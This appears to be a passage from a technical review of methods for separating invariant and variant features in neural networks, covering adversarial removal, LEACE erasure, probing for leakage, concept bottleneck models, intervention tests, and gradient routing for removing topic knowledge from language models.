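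Here $z_v$ and $z_i$ are the variant and invariant features of $x$, primes mark the features of the rotated copy, $D$ is the decoder, and $\Phi_g$ applies the rotation to the variant features. The first term requires the decoder to produce the rotated image from the transformed features. The second requires $z_i$ to be invariant to the rotation, and the third requires $z_v$ to be equivariant.

If $\Phi_g$ is a fixed rotation of the features, the third term excludes mirrored codes. Swarnali and colleagues also allow $\Phi_g$ to be a neural network, and then the term can fail to exclude them. If the variant group also encodes the object, the network could add the angle for one object and subtract it for another, which would still be a valid group action.

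The datasets were rotated handwritten digits, the same digits partly covered by a white square, 414 brain scans, 1,584 three-dimensional shapes of adrenal glands, and aeroplanes against photographs of the sky. On the rotated digits, the generated images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) of 30.6 decibels, compared with 24.0 for the best competing method and 18.6 for an earlier method with a manual split. But image quality is poor evidence for the split. On the partly covered digits, removing the invariance term lowered the ratio only from 27.2 to 27.1, and removing the equivariance term left it at 27.2. On the brain scans, however, using both terms raised the ratio from about 28 to 31.6.

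Swarnali and colleagues tested the split more directly by training classifiers on each group. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy (%) at recognising the digit, or at telling normal adrenal glands from those with a mass.

| Dataset | All features | Variant group | Invariant group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 92.7 | 93.3 | 19.8 |
| Partly covered digits | 93.3 | 94.2 | 44.2 |
| Adrenal glands | 72.2 | 73.2 | 33.2 |

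Swarnali and colleagues count this as successful disentanglement because the discriminative information is in the variant group. But a rotated 4 is still a 4, so by the method's own definition the digit's identity belongs in the invariant group. The shortcut problem would produce a variant group that encodes both the digit and its angle. The objective doesn't penalise a large variant group, and its invariance term even favours one, because that term is zero when the invariant group is empty. The paper doesn't report how many features ended up in each group.

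The shortcut was only partial, however. When the researchers combined the variant features of one aeroplane image with the invariant features of another, the result had the orientation of the first and the sky of the second, so the decoder used the invariant group at least for the background. The low accuracies also understate what the invariant group contains. An accuracy of 33.2% with two possible answers is worse than guessing, but the same classifier ranked a randomly chosen gland with a mass above a randomly chosen normal one about 76% of the time, compared with 81% when it used all the features.

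### Separating what conditions share from what they change

Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, use labels instead of known transformations. Their method, DISCoVeR, is for data from several conditions, such as cells with and without a drug. An invariant group $z$ should encode what the conditions share, and a variant group $w$ what depends on the condition $y$. The objective is

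$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)] + \mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z,w)] - \mathbb{E}[\log g(y|z)] - \alpha_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z) - \alpha_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w).$$

The first two terms reward reconstruction, the first from the invariant group alone and the second from both groups. The third trains a classifier $g$ to predict the condition from the invariant group, and trains the encoder to make the classifier fail. In practice the classifier receives the reconstruction from $z$ instead of $z$ itself, so it can't detect information that the decoder discards. The last two terms penalize the information in each group, like the penalty in a β-VAE.

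The separate reconstruction from $z$ addresses the shortcut problem, because it would fail if the invariant group were empty. The penalty on $w$ also discourages duplication, since repeating what $z$ already contains increases the penalty and does little to improve the reconstruction.

The objective doesn't remove the reference ambiguity. Slavutsky and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique, but only for a given decoder. A different decoder could work equally well with a code whose meaning depends on $z$. They also prove concavity for each encoder only when the other is fixed, which doesn't generally rule out several joint optima.

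In the simplest experiment, the input is the sum of two independent normal variables, $x = z + w$, and the label is the sign of $w$. The exact distribution of each variable is known, so the researchers could measure how far the encoder's output diverged from it, with 0 being a perfect match. The divergence was 0.17 for the invariant variable and 10.10 for the variant one, compared with 1.77 and 12.88 respectively for the best competing methods. Part of the gap between the two groups comes from the set-up, because knowing the sign of $w$ cuts its distribution off at zero, and a normal distribution can't reproduce that.

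Slavutsky and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the two groups, which is 0 when they are independent. On 35,712 photographs of faces with and without glasses, it was 0.030, compared with 0.048 for the next best method. Faces reconstructed from the invariant group alone all had faint glasses, so the group apparently became invariant by encoding a compromise between the two conditions. Low mutual information is evidence that the variant group doesn't copy the invariant group, but it doesn't rule out a mirrored code, which would also have zero mutual information.

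The most realistic test used gene activity in 13,999 blood cells from eight people with lupus. About half the cells had received interferon beta, a protein that stimulates immune cells. The researchers clustered the features and scored how closely the clusters matched the known labels, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). CSVAE is an earlier method that also learns two groups of features.

| Method | Stimulation, from variant group | Cell type, from invariant group | Stimulation, from invariant group (lower is better) |
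|---|---|---|---|
| CSVAE without a classifier | 0.949 | 0.702 | 0.187 |
| CSVAE with a classifier | 0.939 | 0.406 | 0.002 |
| DISCoVeR | 0.946 | 0.688 | 0.002 |

DISCoVeR is the only one of the three that both removed stimulation from the invariant group and kept the cell types well separated there. In the first two columns, it scores slightly lower than CSVAE without a classifier, by about as much as the scores vary between runs.

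DISCoVeR's variant encoder receives the condition label as an input, so the variant group could score 0.946 by copying the label, without finding any effect of interferon in the gene activity. The score does suggest that the code for stimulation has the same meaning across cell types, since reversing it for half of the cells would have broken the match between clusters and labels. Slavutsky and colleagues don't report a cell-type score for the variant group, a score that would show whether the group also encodes what the conditions share.

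## Does each group hold only its own information?

If DISCoVeR's variant group also encodes the cell type, the invariant group's information has leaked into it. Researchers usually look for leakage with a probe. They freeze the network, compute one group's features for many inputs, and train a small model to predict the factor that the group should exclude, such as a phone's orientation for the invariant group. A probe can beat guessing even when there is no leakage, and it can fail to beat guessing when there is.

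### When a probe fails

Some training methods include a probe in the objective. In *adversarial removal*, which DISCoVeR uses, a classifier called the adversary learns to predict the unwanted factor from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the developers may conclude that the information is gone.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked this conclusion on tweets. They trained networks to recognise whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary was trained to predict the author's race (inferred from wording and location), gender or age. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adversary's accuracy fell to about that level. The researchers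 then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its features. These are the fresh classifier's accuracies (%).

| Task of the network | Attribute | Trained without an adversary | Trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In the first row, the adversary reached 49.0% and the fresh classifier 56.0%, although the two had the same architecture and used the same data. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the fresh classifier did even better, at 59.7%. A likely reason for the gap between the two is that the adversary is trained on the output of an encoder that keeps changing in response to it. At each step, the encoder can get past the adversary's current version by storing the information in a form that this version can't detect.

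Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversarial loss, and several adversaries at once. Using five adversaries lowered the accuracy of predicting race to 54.8%, but no setting removed the information completely. They conclude that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" and that it has to be checked with a separately trained classifier. DISCoVeR's score of 0.002 for stimulation in the invariant group needs the same check because it comes from clustering. Clustering reflects the largest differences between cells, and a trained classifier can often use much smaller ones.

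Even a fresh probe can fail because it is too simple or has too little data, so it helps to try the same probe where the information is certainly present. When Elazar and Goldberg trained a network directly to predict race, it was 83.9% accurate, so the tweets contain far more information about race than one would infer from the 56.0%. Likewise, if a probe can't recover a phone's orientation from all 128 features, its failure on the 32 invariant ones is only weak evidence that they lack that information.

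### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear probes can be made to fail with certainty. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the features have the same mean in every category. "Better" means a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, as the usual ones are.

One direction of the proof assumes that all the categories have the same mean. A linear classifier's average output over a category equals its output at the category's mean, so its average output is the same for every category. With a convex loss, replacing all the outputs in a category with their average never increases the loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

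Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the features and the labels, which is what the covariance penalty of Cheung and colleagues pushed towards. The LEACE method achieves this for existing features with a single formula:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Among all linear edits that equalise the means, this one changes the features least. In a test on short biographies, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

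The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear probes. Suppose a feature is 0 whenever the phone is upright, and is −1 or 1 equally often when the phone is upside down. Its mean is 0 in both cases, so a linear probe trained with a standard loss gives it zero weight. But a nonlinear probe can identify the orientation by squaring the feature, which gives 0 when the phone is upright and 1 when it is upside down.

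In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. They used LEACE to erase attributes from four image models' features for photographs of faces, then tried to recover those attributes with probes. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the image model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

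*LEACE* conjectures that it is infeasible to hide a factor from every nonlinear probe without ruining the features, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. The later layers of a network are usually nonlinear too, so they may be able to use information that no linear probe can find.

### When a probe succeeds

A probe can also predict the excluded factor from a group with no leakage. Von Kügelgen and colleagues ran a simulation with five invariant and five variant factors. They trained an invariant group of five features and tried to predict both kinds of factors from it. These are the average $R^2$ scores over three runs.

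| Simulated factors | Invariant factors | Variant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and every variant factor changes in each pair | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Independent, and each variant factor changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| As above, but correlated within each group | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| As above, and the variant factors depend on the invariant ones | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The rises to 0.37 and 0.80 have different causes. When the invariant factors are correlated with one another, about three features are enough to encode nearly all of their variation. Training then uses the spare features for variant information, so the 0.37 reflects real leakage. In the last row, the variant factors are partly a linear function of the invariant ones, so even a perfect invariant group would predict them fairly well. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the 0.80 to this. But the factors in that row are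 also correlated within each group, so some of the 0.80 could be leakage, and the score alone doesn't show how much.

A small calculation shows how large the innocent part can be. Let $c$ be an invariant factor and $s$ a variant one, both with variance 1, and let

$$s = 0.9c + e,$$

where $e$ is noise independent of $c$. Since $0.9^2 = 0.81$, the noise has variance 0.19. The best prediction of $s$ from $c$ is $0.9c$, and its error is $e$. A feature that copies $c$ exactly therefore explains $1 - 0.19 = 81\%$ of the variance of $s$, although nothing has leaked into it.

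A lower score wouldn't show that a feature is cleaner. The table compares the copy with two other features, assuming all the variables are normally distributed.

| Feature | Share of $c$ it explains | Share of $s$ it explains | Share of $s$ it explains together with $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| $s - 0.9c$ | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |
| $c - 0.9s$ | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |

The feature $s - 0.9c$ equals $e$, the part of $s$ unrelated to $c$. An invariant group should exclude all the information in this feature, yet an ordinary probe for $s$ scores much lower on it than on the clean copy.

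The last feature is $c$ minus just enough of $s$ to remove the correlation with $s$. It is independent of $s$, so no probe can predict $s$ from it, not even a nonlinear one. But it explains only 19% of the variance in $c$, and anyone who also knows $c$ can calculate $s$ exactly from it. As with height and foot length, requiring independence reduces accuracy when the factors are correlated, and here it also adds information about $s$ that the group should exclude.

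### Tests that allow for correlation

The last column of the table suggests a better test, which is to ask whether the group contains information about $s$ beyond what $c$ already provides. One predicts $s$ from the true value of $c$ alone, then from $c$ and the group $z$ together, and computes

$$\frac{R^2_{c,z} - R^2_c}{1 - R^2_c}.$$

If adding the group raises the score from 0.81 to 0.90, the group accounts for $0.09/0.19$, or 47%, of the variation in $s$ that $c$ leaves unexplained. For the clean copy this fraction is 0, and for the other two features it is 1. The model that predicts $s$ from $c$ has to be flexible. If it can fit only straight lines and the true relation is curved, a group that encodes the square of $c$ will appear to add information.

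When $c$ is a category, the test amounts to probing within each category. He and colleagues did this with chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The features were meant to help diagnose pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, which is used to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone could predict the tube with a score of 0.886.

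After the researchers used LEACE to erase the tube from the features, probes predicted it with a score of 0.804. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the probes scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the erasure, so the features still held information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. The overall score doesn't show this because it is lower than the score from the diagnosis alone. He and colleagues call the information that can be inferred from the diagnosis "imputation" and the rest "conditional leakage".

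The erasure also lowered a linear classifier's score for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues prove that if the diagnosis and the tube are associated, the tube can't be made undetectable to linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis unless the features also lose all linear information about the diagnosis. Erasing the tube only within each diagnosis kept the diagnostic score at 0.865 and left about the same conditional leakage, 0.767.

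For phone data, the conditional test would check whether the invariant group helps predict the orientation among windows with the same activity. But the volunteer's identity is also an invariant factor. If one volunteer always carries the phone upside down, features that identify the volunteer will predict the orientation even if they don't encode it. The test therefore has to control for every invariant factor correlated with the orientation, and often nobody has measured them all.

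An experimenter who can change $s$ while holding $c$ fixed doesn't need to measure $c$. If the invariant group depends only on the invariant factors, its features won't change when $s$ changes, even if they predict $s$ well in ordinary data. With phone recordings, the experimenter can rotate each window in software and compare the resulting change in the invariant features to the distance between different windows, as Kvinge and colleagues do.

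Even a small shift in the features can carry a lot of information if it is always in a direction along which they otherwise hardly vary. The experimenter can check for this with a probe after randomly rotating every test window, with all rotations equally likely. This makes the direction of gravity unrelated to the activity, the wearer and everything else that rotation doesn't change. If a probe can then predict this direction from the invariant group, the group leaks orientation information. The same windows can test the variant group, because a group that encodes only orientation can no longer help predict the activity.

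Elazar and Goldberg used a similar safeguard when they trained networks on tweets in which the attribute was correlated with the sentiment. If 80% of the positive tweets come from men and 80% of the negative ones from women, a feature that encodes only sentiment predicts gender with 80% accuracy. They therefore trained and tested the fresh classifiers on balanced data, where sentiment doesn't predict the attribute. The classifiers still predicted race with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for a network trained on balanced tweets, so the correlation in the training data had increased the actual leakage as well.

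A probe can miss information about the orientation even when the orientation is randomised. He et al. give an example with two independent coin flips. The equivalent for phones would be a feature that is 1 when either the person is sitting or the phone is upside down, but not both. If each condition is equally likely to be true or false, the feature alone reveals nothing about the orientation, but the feature and the posture together determine it completely. Turning the phone over would expose this immediately, because the feature would change.

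### Separate groups can be empty

*Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (Liu, Thermos and colleagues, 2021) proposes two measures that, unlike probes, don't need labels for the factors. They are for image networks whose invariant group is a stack of image-like channels.

*Distance correlation* measures whether two groups depend on each other. For a set of images, one computes the distance between every pair of images in the invariant group, and does the same in the variant group. After centring both tables of distances (subtracting row and column averages), one checks whether the entries rise and fall together:

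$$\mathrm{DC}(C,S) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}(C,S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}(C,C)\,\mathrm{dCov}(S,S)}}, \qquad \mathrm{dCov}(C,S) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}.$$

$A$ and $B$ are the centred tables and $N$ is the number of images. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a lower score means the groups are more separate. With finite data it rarely reaches 0. On computer-generated teapots, the outline and the colour scored 0.17 although they were independent by design. When the researchers replaced the colour with a "style" made up of the two viewing angles and the amount of red, the score rose to 0.53.

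A low distance correlation doesn't show that the split worked, because a group of pure noise is independent of everything. The other group could then hold all the invariant and variant information. In the teapot test, replacing the colour with random numbers gave the lowest distance correlation, 0.05.

*Information Over Bias* is meant to detect empty groups. It is the error of a decoder trained to reconstruct the images from a constant input, divided by the error of a decoder trained to reconstruct them from a single group. The decoder with constant input can learn only what all the images have in common. If its error is 0.10 and the other decoder's is 0.02, the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 means that the group contributes nothing. The measure is rough at low values. Random numbers in place of the teapot's outline scored 1.41, not far below the true outline's 1.73. The measure also counts any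 information about the pixels, regardless of which factor that information describes.

Liu and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the designs of three published networks and compared how separate the groups were with how well each network performed. The results below are for a network that locates body parts in fashion photographs, where performance is the similarity between the predicted and true positions.

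| Version of the network | Distance correlation between groups | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Different decoder (two versions) | 0.25 and 0.36 | 0.58 and 0.64 |
| Original | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| One style vector for the whole image | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Without the equivariance loss | 0.76 | 0.47 |

Performance peaked at an intermediate level of separation, which Liu and colleagues call a "sweet spot". They report similar patterns for a network that outlines structures in heart scans and for one that translates between kinds of street scenes. They warn that pushing for more separation can harm both performance and the interpretability of the invariant group.

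The evidence that separation itself causes the harm is weaker, because each version changes part of the network, and that change can affect performance directly. Changing the heart-scan network's decoder raised its performance from 0.62 to 0.75, while the distance correlation rose only from 0.49 to 0.52. That network's variant group also had an Information Over Bias of about 1 in every version, so it contributed almost nothing to the reconstructions. Liu and colleagues suggest that an average style is good enough because the scans look so alike.

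The researchers judged interpretability by looking at images of the channels, without a numerical score. They counted an invariant group as interpretable if different objects or body parts appeared in different channels. By this standard, the original networks for body parts and heart scans were more interpretable than the versions whose groups were most correlated. But the original street-scene network spread objects across its channels, even though it had the lowest distance correlation of the three originals, at 0.44. Interpretability seemed to depend most on whether the design restricted each channel, for example by forcing it to represent a single compact blob.

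### Leakage into features with names

In a *concept bottleneck model*, people choose what each feature should mean. The network first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts the final label from these alone. It is trained on the correct value of every concept, so each feature has a far more definite target than an invariant or variant group does, and might seem less likely to hold other information.

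Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a network's concept probabilities can leak information that the concepts themselves do not contain. They used images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so they contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network still predicted whether the digit was odd or even from the two concept probabilities with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The concept network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training did not reward it for encoding the answer.

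The information is in the exact probabilities. A digit that looks a little like a 4 might get a 0.03 probability of being a 4, and another digit 0.001. Both round to "no", but the difference reflects the digits' shapes. The "is 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and this direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Adding unnamed features for other information doesn't necessarily keep that information out of the named ones. The unnamed features play the role of a variant group, which is supposed to take up what the invariant group excludes. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this approach with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that was true when at least two of them were. The correct values of two concepts allow a ranking score of at most 0.875, because the label depends on the third whenever the first two disagree.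 A network whose named features covered only those two concepts scored 0.999, so its features must also have carried information about the third. An added unnamed feature didn't consistently take up the third concept across repeated runs, and it sometimes encoded the named ones as well. Removing the correlations between features didn't prevent leakage either.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the problem using two terms from information theory. A feature is *sufficient* if it retains all the information about its concept and *minimal* if it contains nothing else. Training a feature to predict its concept rewards sufficiency but doesn't penalise extra information.

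### How recent work measures concept leakage

Several recent measures compare the learned features with the true concept values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one linear classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the learned ones. Its leakage score is positive when the learned concepts give better predictions. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues estimate the extra information directly in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). They tested their estimate mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

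Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, draws on this work and on *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) to define two forms of leakage. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the learned feature, $Y$ the label and $I$ mutual information. Then

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

is *task leakage*, and

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

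is *inter-concept leakage*. Subtracting what the true concept reveals allows for correlation, so a perfect copy of a concept gets a score of zero. But the subtraction compares totals, and a feature can lose some information about its own concept while gaining information it shouldn't have. The feature $s - 0.9c$ from the earlier table would count as free of leakage, because it reveals less about $s$ than $c$ does.

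These scores also don't measure whether the network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two models with richer concept features, and 0.002 for a fourth model. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) changes the data instead. One of its tests shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. Shuffling preserves the labels' statistics but removes their connection to the images, so if the model still predicts the final label well, its concept features must be carrying information other than the concepts. Another test replaces the model's own concept values with the true ones, which lowers accuracy if the model was relying on information outside the concepts.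 The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in either test, while an earlier model with continuous concept features leaked strongly.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be useful because the named concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that can use nothing else will be inaccurate. On bird photographs with only 22 named concepts, a model without extra features identified the species with 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed features reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. Of the five features with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3, about as many as two training runs of the model without extra features (4.45).

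Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage *benign* if the additional information stays in a separate part of the features and setting a concept to its true value still has the right effect on the answer. Training needed a suitable loss term to encourage this, and without one the overlap was only 2.0. Even when leakage is benign, a person who reads the 22 concepts doesn't learn what the 500 unnamed features contributed to a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but argues that a model without leakage explains no more and is much less accurate.

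## Does the network use the groups as labelled?

A probe that recovers the activity from the variant group shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Suppose the classifier in Shen and colleagues' motion network were a single linear layer that computed six scores, one for each activity, as weighted sums of the 128 features. The scores would depend on at most six directions in the feature space, so the features could change along at least 122 other directions without affecting any score. A probe might find the phone's orientation or a second copy of the activity along those directions, but neither would influence the network's answer.

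Researchers intervene on the network to find out which features affect its output. They change some features, keep the others fixed, run the remaining layers and compare the new output with the original.

### Three interventions on a walking window

To delete a group, the experimenter overwrites it with values that carry no information about the window. For the variant group, the experimenter computes all 128 features, replaces each of the 96 variant ones with its average over many windows, and passes the result to the classifier. Averages are safer than zeros. A feature that is always 10 doesn't distinguish one window from another, but if the classifier subtracts 10 from it, setting it to 0 shifts the score by 10 and may change every answer.

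Deletion results are most informative when reported separately for each activity. If the only effect of deleting the variant group is that the classifier confuses sitting with standing, the group may well encode orientation, as its label indicates, but the classifier relies on it to tell those two activities apart.

If both groups encode the activity, deleting either one may change nothing, so the experimenter also has to try deleting both together. Networks can also compensate for a deletion. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that language models with some of their specialised subnetworks switched off could sometimes still reach the correct answer by a different route. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the network had not been using the deleted part.

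A swap replaces a group of features with the same group from another window. For example, window A shows someone walking with the phone upright, and window B shows someone jogging with it upside down. The experimenter combines the invariant features of A with the variant features of B. The classifier should output "walking", and any decoder should produce readings of someone walking with the phone upside down. A mirrored code like the one in Szabó and colleagues' example would produce the wrong orientation. Swapping A with a rotated copy of itself would reveal less. If the invariant group is perfectly invariant, the combined features are exactly those of the rotated copy, so the test only repeats the measurement of rotation consistency.

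A traversal moves the features along one direction in small increments. Moving along a direction that encodes tilt should gradually tilt the phone in the decoded readings without changing the person's steps. Changing a single feature can be a poor choice of direction. For example, if two features encode an angle as its cosine and sine, lowering only the cosine from 1 to 0 turns the code (1, 0) into (0, 0), which doesn't represent any angle.

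If the labels are right and the windows are randomly rotated, so that orientation gives no clue to the activity, the results should be as follows.

| Intervention | Classifier's answer | Decoded readings |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the variant group | Unchanged | Same activity, orientation lost |
| Delete the invariant group | No better than guessing | Same orientation, activity lost |
| Swap in another window's variant group | Unchanged | Same activity, the other window's orientation |
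| Swap in another window's invariant group | The other window's activity | The other window's activity, same orientation |
| Move along a variant direction | Unchanged | The phone turns gradually |

Shen and colleagues' motion network has no decoder, so only the middle column applies to it.

In an autoencoder, a feature can be correlated with a factor and still have no effect on that factor in the decoder's output, as Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, point out. They test this by replacing one feature with a random value, decoding, and encoding the result again. The response of feature $k$ to a change in feature $j$ is

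$$M_{jk} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|h_k(\tilde z) - h_k(z)\big|^2},$$

where $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the features before and after the replacement, and $h$ decodes and re-encodes them. If the decoder ignores feature $j$, then $M_{jj}$ is 0. If re-encoding fully recovers the new value, $M_{jj}$ is about 1 for features with variance 1. Two features that encode one angle together would each respond to a change in the other, which is a sign that they belong in the same group.

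### Swapping the "nuisance" features of an image

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) carried out a swap in an image classifier that can also run backwards. It has as many features as the image has pixel values, and every set of features corresponds to exactly one image. A few of the features are the class scores, 10 for handwritten digits and 1,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues call the rest "nuisance" variables, and the classifier doesn't use them to choose a class.

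The researchers combined the class scores $z_s$ of one image with the nuisance features $\tilde z_n$ of another and ran the network backwards:

$$x = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

The decoded images looked like the ones that had supplied the nuisance features. An image could clearly show one digit but have exactly the class scores of another. With photographs, too, the visible content changed completely while all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 24.7% to 30.4% for four other networks, so it was not unusually weak. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same problem in a conventional network by searching for images with nearly identical scores.

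By construction, the nuisance group has no influence on the classifier's answers, so a deletion test would make it look irrelevant. But the decoded images show that it contains most of what a person would use to recognise the object. A separate classifier trained on the nuisance features alone misread 0.34% of the test digits, slightly fewer than the original classifier's 0.39%.

The combined features don't come from any real image. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the decoded images would follow the true distribution only if the two groups were independent. The experiment therefore shows how the classifier can fail on unusual inputs, including failures that would not show up on ordinary test images.

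A related experiment shows that such a classifier may instead rely on a single pixel. The researchers added one pixel to each training digit, and its position identified the class. Two networks with standard training made no errors on these images, but without the pixel their error rates were 57% and 74%, so they had largely failed to use the digit's shape, which was still present.

Jacobsen and colleagues then changed the loss to penalise class information in the nuisance features. Without the pixel, the error rate fell to 35%. On ordinary digits, swapping nuisance features now changed only the style of the writing. A separate classifier trained on those features was wrong 27.7% of the time, far more than 0.34% but far less than the 90% or so expected from guessing, so the features still contained a good deal of information about the digit.

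Most classifiers can't run backwards, so Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, train a separate autoencoder and an invertible network that together supply what the classifier's features leave out. These networks can generate many images for the same features. The images share the information the classifier has kept and differ in what it has discarded. Rombach and colleagues can also edit one property, such as whether a person is smiling, and give the new image to the classifier to see whether its output changes. Their method generates only images that are likely given the training data, so it would tend to miss the strange combinations that Jacobsen and colleagues found.

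### Gradient routing: assigning regions during training

A developer can also try to control which part of a network learns what. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues do this by blocking some of the gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust each parameter. They replace an internal value $a$ with

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where "stop" passes on the value but blocks its gradient. The sum always equals $a$, so the network computes the same output as before. With $m = 1$ the example trains the parameters behind $a$ as usual, and with $m = 0$ it doesn't train them through this value.

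In their first experiment, they trained an autoencoder with 32 features on handwritten digits. They used the digits 0–4 to train the top 16 features and the digits 5–9 to train the bottom 16. They also penalised large feature values and correlations between the two halves. To test the split, they trained another decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the bottom half alone, without letting this training affect the encoder. The table shows this decoder's average error per pixel.

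| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing without penalties, one decoder per set of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither, trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the first row, which is the intended result, the reconstructions of 0–4 were nearly the same whatever the digit, so the bottom half contained little information about them. The last row shows that this is hard to achieve, because even an autoencoder trained without the digits 0–4 computed features from which a new decoder could reconstruct them. Routing alone did not produce the split either, and Cloud and colleagues call separate features for different digits "unnatural".

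A new decoder, like a probe, tests only what information is present. To test what a network uses, Cloud and colleagues deleted part of a language model. They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a small region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters, then deleted the region. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The deletion was not selective, evidently because the rest of the model had come to depend on the region for ordinary text too. They repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then retrained it on two virology examples. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology texts, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

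In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) addressed this dependence during training. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and let the biology articles update only a small set of parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched this set off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. Deleting the set then removed biology knowledge and only slightly worsened predictions on other topics. On those topics, the model did about as well as a standard model trained with 5% less computation.

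The researchers also tested whether the knowledge was still hidden elsewhere in the model. If it was, the model should relearn it quickly. The model needed 350 steps of retraining to reach a standard model's level in biology, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology or related sciences. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after ordinary training needed only 50 steps.

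In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, giving each of several specialised topics its own removable module. They compared each model that had a module removed with a model that had never been trained on that topic. This is a fairer standard than total failure on the topic, because general knowledge always helps a little. In a test with children's stories, a model with one topic's module removed performed on that topic as well as a standard model 61% of the way through its training, compared with 65% for a model that had never been trained on the topic. The researchers also performed a kind of traversal, turning a module's output up from zero to full strength. Performance on the module's topic rose to the standard model's level, while performance on general text stayed the same.

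The method also works when some labels are missing. In a test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, the researchers labelled only half of the training data. The figure for deleted topics was 60%, compared with 85% for models trained without the labelled examples. They think the method still works because, once a module has specialised, similar unlabelled examples mostly train that same module, but they haven't tested this directly. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a topic overlaps heavily with knowledge the model should keep.

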